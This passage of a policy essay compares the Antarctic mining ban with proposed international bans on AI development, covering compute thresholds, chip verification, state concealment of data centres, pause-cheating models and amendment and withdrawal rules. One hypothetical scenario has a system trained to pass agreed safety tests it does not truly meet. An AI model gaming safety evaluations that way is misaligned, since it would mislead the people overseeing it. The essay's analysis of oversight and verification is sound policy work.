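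Either way, an AI ban would face pressure from its first day. The Antarctic ban has never had to restrain strong demand, so we can infer little from its long survival about how well the same rules would restrain AI developers.

Most of those developers are also private companies. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, warns that a company could do forbidden work in a country with lax rules and profit from it elsewhere. The Antarctic ban applies to companies only through governments. Article 13(1) of the Protocol, as published by the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, requires each party to take appropriate measures, including laws and enforcement, to ensure compliance. Compliance is easier to ensure when a company has to send ships to a remote continent than when it can rent computers abroad.

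#### Speed of change

Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in AI. A 50-year wait before review would be more than eighty times as long as that lead.

A fixed limit on computing power also loosens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level at which monitoring begins under their draft. After 50 years it would take one or two operations. That last figure is absurd, and it shows only that nobody can set a limit today and expect it to still be useful in 2076. The draft restricts research on better algorithms for this reason, but Scher calls the difficulty of verifying such a restriction one of the plan's weak points.

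Even if research stopped, cheating would become more effective the longer a pause lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together but keep installing chips. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. As the pause continues, the leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, and monitoring has to become more intensive. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months.

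Gan describes these numbers as illustrative. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause, and that overtaking a paused rival is valuable even if the rival later regains the lead. A treaty that limited chip production would slow the growth in computing power. But inspections that are good enough in the first year may not be by the third, even if neither side has improved its AI.

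#### Concealment

In Antarctica, a government can call mineral surveying science, but it could not pass off an oil platform as research for long. Under an AI prohibition, a state might hide the banned development itself.

The largest data centres are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. But it notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply that much, and that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued, the same computing would need only about 12 megawatts after five years. One estimate cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, so inspectors would have to tell a secret one apart from hundreds of others.

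According to *How to Catch a GPU*, hidden capacity becomes too hard to detect as the limit falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it located held only 15% of the total. Intelligence agencies presumably know more. A state could also spread training over many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as a growing challenge for inspectors.

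A model is a file that anyone can copy, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs concludes that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". The chips needed to train a model are easier to inspect. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make the central component of nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they left. The institute points out that the Chinese company SMIC produced advanced chips within a year of tighter American controls, so the number of factories may soon grow, and a ban would be easier to verify if it began before then.

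#### Who could build it, and who would suffer

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. An agreement could therefore begin with those two countries but would later need to include others.

Pollution from an Antarctic mine would do most of its damage in Antarctica, while a superintelligence that escaped control could kill people in countries that had never built an advanced AI model. Those countries have a better claim to a say over AI than most states have over Antarctic oil, but less power to influence the United States or China.

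#### Ending the ban too late or too soon

If the mining ban lasted too long, the oil would still be there when it ended, but an overlong AI ban could lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, and that governments could abuse the surveillance it requires.

Ending the AI ban too soon could be far worse. Governments can close a mine and clean up at least part of a spill, but they cannot recall a model that someone has copied, and if the mistake killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct it.

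In Gan's model, each extra year of pause reduces the risk by less than the year before. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If they instead pause together and continue safety research, it falls to 27% after one year, 7% after two, 2.3% after three and 1.5% after four. Suppose that a year's delay is 2% as bad as a catastrophe (an invented figure). A third year of pause is then worthwhile because it removes almost five percentage points of risk, but a fourth removes less than one, which is too little to justify the delay. Someone who counted the loss of all future generations would consider a year's delay much less bad relative to a catastrophe, and would wait longer.

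These results depend on the assumption that the danger ends once one country completes the transition to advanced AI. If the other country carries on and can still cause a catastrophe, the two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%. A ban can allow time for safety research, but the rules that replace it may matter more than how long it lasts.

### What each rule would do

#### Continuation by default

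The mining ban continues unless governments agree on something else. In an AI treaty, this rule would stop a government that wanted to resume development from getting its way by refusing to negotiate, as it apparently could under Finke's five-year agreement. But a ban could also continue after the danger had passed, and its defenders would not have to give a reason.

Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol does not need updating because it bans all mineral activity except research. But a ban on AI training above 10^24 operations would permit more capable systems every year, so its protection would weaken if governments deadlocked over lowering the limit.

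An AI treaty should therefore be easier to tighten than to loosen. A technical body might lower the limit by majority vote, while raising it would require the full procedure. Governments would worry, with some reason, that officials could keep lowering the limit. If algorithms improved enough, the limit might eventually cover home computers, and enforcing it would mean searching people's homes.

#### A fixed period before review

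A waiting period discourages companies from building data centres in the hope that the ban will end next year. It also gives safety researchers time to work without a campaign for repeal at every annual meeting.

But any date is a guess about when the danger will have changed, and fifty years is a poor guess for AI. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

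Governments could review the ban and the way they verify it on separate dates. They might wait five years before considering whether to lift the ban, but on Gan's numbers they would have to change inspections in less than two years. The Antarctic rules allow something similar, because the parties can amend them by unanimous agreement.

#### Separate adoption and ratification

Two leaders at a summit could not immediately end an AI ban if their legislatures had to ratify the decision. The delay would also give independent researchers a chance to find faults in the safety evidence before the change became binding.

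However, companies would start building before the last country ratified the change. A data centre can be built in months, so hundreds of firms could finish while parliaments were still debating, which would make it politically hard to vote no. A treaty could reduce this pressure by forbidding preparations until the change entered into force, but violations would be hard to spot because a data centre for running existing models looks much like one for training new ones.

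The evidence could also go out of date. If ratification took three years and algorithms improved threefold each year, developers could do with one computing operation what had taken 27 when governments voted. A safety finding based on systems that existed at the vote might not apply to those companies could build after ratification. An AI treaty would need to require a new assessment shortly before the ban ended, which the Antarctic rules do not.

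#### A veto for named founding states

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could end the ban between themselves. A founders' veto would prevent this, because any other founder could withhold consent until it was satisfied.

A state could also refuse to agree until it got something in return. Finke warns that a state gains considerable influence over keeping an agreement in force if the agreement can't end without its participation. A country that was behind in AI might hold up the change to get access to chips, while one that was ahead might prefer a permanent freeze to a race it could lose. Nobody could easily distinguish these motives from honest concern about safety.

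Choosing the founders would be difficult. The states that matter most today include those that supply the chip industry as well as those that build models. TSMC in Taiwan makes many of the world's chips, but China would hardly accept Taiwan as a founding state. The list would also become outdated. In 20 years, a founder with no AI industry might still have a veto while a new AI power had none. The Antarctic list has avoided this problem because the Consultative Parties have barely changed since 1991.

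#### A successor regime in force first

If an AI ban ended with nothing in its place, developers would probably resume their race with more chips than before. Requiring a binding regime before the ban could end would prevent that. This is the Antarctic rule that the AI drafts most obviously lack, and Gan's 79% figure shows why it might matter.

The Antarctic condition would need strengthening, because it sets no limit on harm. An AI regime could meet an equivalent condition by creating a licensing office that approved everything. A better condition would require inspectors already at work, the power to stop a training run, and penalties enforceable across borders, as Pearce recommends.

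Each extra requirement makes the condition harder to meet. Finke considers making a global AI project a condition for ending the limit, and worries that governments would be reluctant to create something that might become more powerful than they are. The condition might then go unmet for reasons unrelated to safety. Negotiators would also be writing rules for systems nobody had built, whereas oil companies could describe an offshore rig in detail to negotiators in the 1980s.

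#### Conditional withdrawal

The Antarctic exit rule makes an indefinite ban easier to sign, because no state can keep the others bound forever. It also gives governments that want to leave a reason to try the review procedure first.

The clause would be dangerous in an AI treaty because one departing state could endanger everyone. It would also be too slow for some emergencies, such as a country outside the treaty starting to build a superintelligence. Members would have no right to leave until a conference had adopted a change and three years had passed. Finke's four months' notice suits that emergency better, but it gives the other members little time to respond if a member leaves to race. Four months is also shorter than the notice period in about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites.

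No single notice period suits both situations. A treaty could keep a long notice period for a state that withdraws on its own, and let the members suspend the ban together if an outsider comes close to overtaking them. But suspending the ban means joining the race, so the members would want to try to stop the outsider first.

### Two lessons from the Minerals Convention

The 1988 *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* required governments to agree by consensus to open an area for a particular mineral before any company could apply for a licence there. An AI treaty could do the same with types of system. The parties might first agree by consensus to allow licence applications for large models that predict protein structures, and then license individual training runs by majority vote. Governments would decide whether a type of system was acceptable before a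 particular company had money at stake, and they could learn from allowing one type without lifting the whole ban.

The boundaries between categories of AI would be harder to police than those between minerals. Drilling for oil doesn't produce coal, but training a medical model on general text might produce a system that could also write computer viruses. The categories would have to specify the training data and computing power allowed, and inspectors would have to test what the finished model could do.

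An AI treaty should not copy the protection that the convention gave to operators. Under Article 42(2), the Commission could redraw an opened area only if this did not harm exploration or development it had already authorised. Article 64(7) protected approved management schemes from later amendments. Investors in an oil field need that kind of security. In AI, a discovery about one model could reveal a danger in every similar model, so a regulator would need to be able to suspend the licences for all of them at once. The treaty should require broad agreement to open a category but allow a few members to pause it.

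The other lesson is that governments may never ratify a finished regime, just as none ratified the convention. An AI successor regime could fail the same way if a founding state changed government after the talks finished. The treaty would then have no lawful way to end the ban.

Negotiators could reduce that risk by bringing the regime into force for one narrow category first. Legislatures would only have to approve something modest, and inspectors would gain experience before anyone relied on them for the most dangerous systems. A single founder could still block the regime by refusing to ratify it, but governments would find out whether it could be ratified before working for years on the complete version.

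### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration, not taken from any treaty or proposal. It applies the Antarctic structure to an agreement with 40 parties, including 24 founders, but shortens the wait before review from 50 years to five.

> The prohibition continues until an amendment lifting it enters into force. Once this Agreement has been in force for five years, any party may at any time call a review conference. The conference adopts an amendment lifting all or part of the prohibition if at least 21 of the 40 parties vote for it, including at least 18 of the 24 founders. The amendment must contain a binding regime for licensing, inspecting and stopping the AI development that it permits. The amendment and its regime enter into force together, when all 24 founders have ratified them. If they have not entered into force within three years of adoption, any party may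 withdraw on two years' notice. The prohibition and all inspections apply to that party until it leaves.

Seven founders can block adoption, and one can block entry into force. The 16 other parties cannot block anything by themselves, because 21 founders are enough for a majority. No party could leave until ten years after the agreement takes effect.

#### Good evidence and one refusal

Suppose safety researchers have solved the main problems, independent teams have confirmed their results, and 39 parties vote to lift the ban. Twenty-three founders ratify, but the last one refuses because it fears mass unemployment.

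Under paragraph 5, the ban stays in force for everyone, but after three years the other parties can give notice, and two years later they can leave. They would leave without the successor regime, because it is part of the amendment that never entered into force. They could sign an identical regime among themselves, but each would have to ratify it again, and some might prefer no regime. One refusal could therefore delay useful AI for five years and then leave the world less regulated than the amendment would have.

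If paragraph 5 required 22 founders instead of 24, the amendment would enter into force unless at least three founders refused. Alternatively, a refusal could lapse after a year unless two other founders supported it. Both changes rest on the assumption that a lone objector is probably wrong.

#### A majority accepts weak evidence

In the second case, developers present a system that has passed every agreed safety test, but they trained it to do well on those tests. This fits Finke's expectation that companies will work hard to satisfy whatever condition a treaty sets, whether or not the danger has gone. Thirty parties, including 20 founders, are convinced, but four other founders think the tests are worthless.

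The conference adopts the amendment, since nothing in paragraph 3 concerns the quality of the evidence. The four founders then refuse to ratify it, and paragraph 5 keeps the ban in force. Their veto blocks a bad decision here, but it blocked a good one in the first case, because the rule only counts governments and so gives the same result in both cases.

The protection is temporary, because paragraph 6 lets the 20 convinced founders leave after five years unless someone has exposed the flaw in the tests by then. If three more founders had voted no, the amendment would have failed with only 17 founders' votes, even with the support of all 16 other parties, and no party would have gained the right to leave.

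The result could change if an independent scientific panel had to approve the evidence before any vote. Without the panel's approval there would have been no adoption, so the exit would also have stayed closed. But the panel could be wrong, or governments could fill it with people who agreed with them. In the first case, an overly cautious panel would have added another veto.

#### The successor regime stalls

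Suppose all 40 parties want to lift the ban but cannot agree on who should get licences or whether inspectors may enter military data centres. The talks last eight years.

In this case there is no regime, so under paragraph 4 there is no valid amendment to vote on. The three years in paragraph 6 therefore never begin, and no government can leave. The ban continues even though no government still defends it. Frustrated governments might break the ban, or they might agree on a regime that provides for inspectors but has no budget to pay them.

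If the regime were instead a separate treaty, the conference could adopt an amendment that lifted the ban once the regime was in force, and the three years would begin immediately. If the talks on the regime still failed, every party would gain the right to leave, even though nobody had refused to ratify anything. That would put pressure on the negotiators, but it would also reward any government that wanted an unregulated race and could keep the talks going for three years.

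Using the words "all or part" in paragraph 3 would be safer, because the parties could then lift the ban for one category, such as the protein models, with a regime simple enough to agree on. They could leave military data centres closed to licensed training until they had agreed how to inspect them.

#### A state prepares in secret to leave

In the last case, a founding state that is behind in AI votes for an amendment but does not ratify it. It gives notice three years later and leaves two years after that. The clause allows all of this, but in the meantime the state has also been illegally hiding chips in small data centres.

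The outcome depends on whether inspectors find the chips in time, not on the voting rules. In Gan's model, a follower that starts secret development a year into a pause catches up in only 8.6 months, so discovering it after ten months is too late. The two years' notice in paragraph 6 would help only against a state that obeyed the ban until it left. A state that began secret training when it gave notice might overtake the others while still officially a member.

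Counting chips at the factory from the start of the agreement would change this outcome more than any new majority would. The clause could also delay the two years' notice until inspectors had accounted for all the state's chips. A state willing to cheat might ignore that rule too, but other governments would learn something from its refusal to let the inspectors finish.

The clause also does not specify what the other parties may do if they find the chips. In Gan's model, the threat that they will restart their own development deters cheating, but paragraph 1 would forbid them to do so. General treaty law allows states to suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but they could argue for months about whether the breach was serious enough. The two 2025 drafts rely instead on coercing the cheat. An explicit right to resume development would be quicker to use and would make the threat more credible,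 but a government that used it would be joining the race the treaty was meant to prevent.
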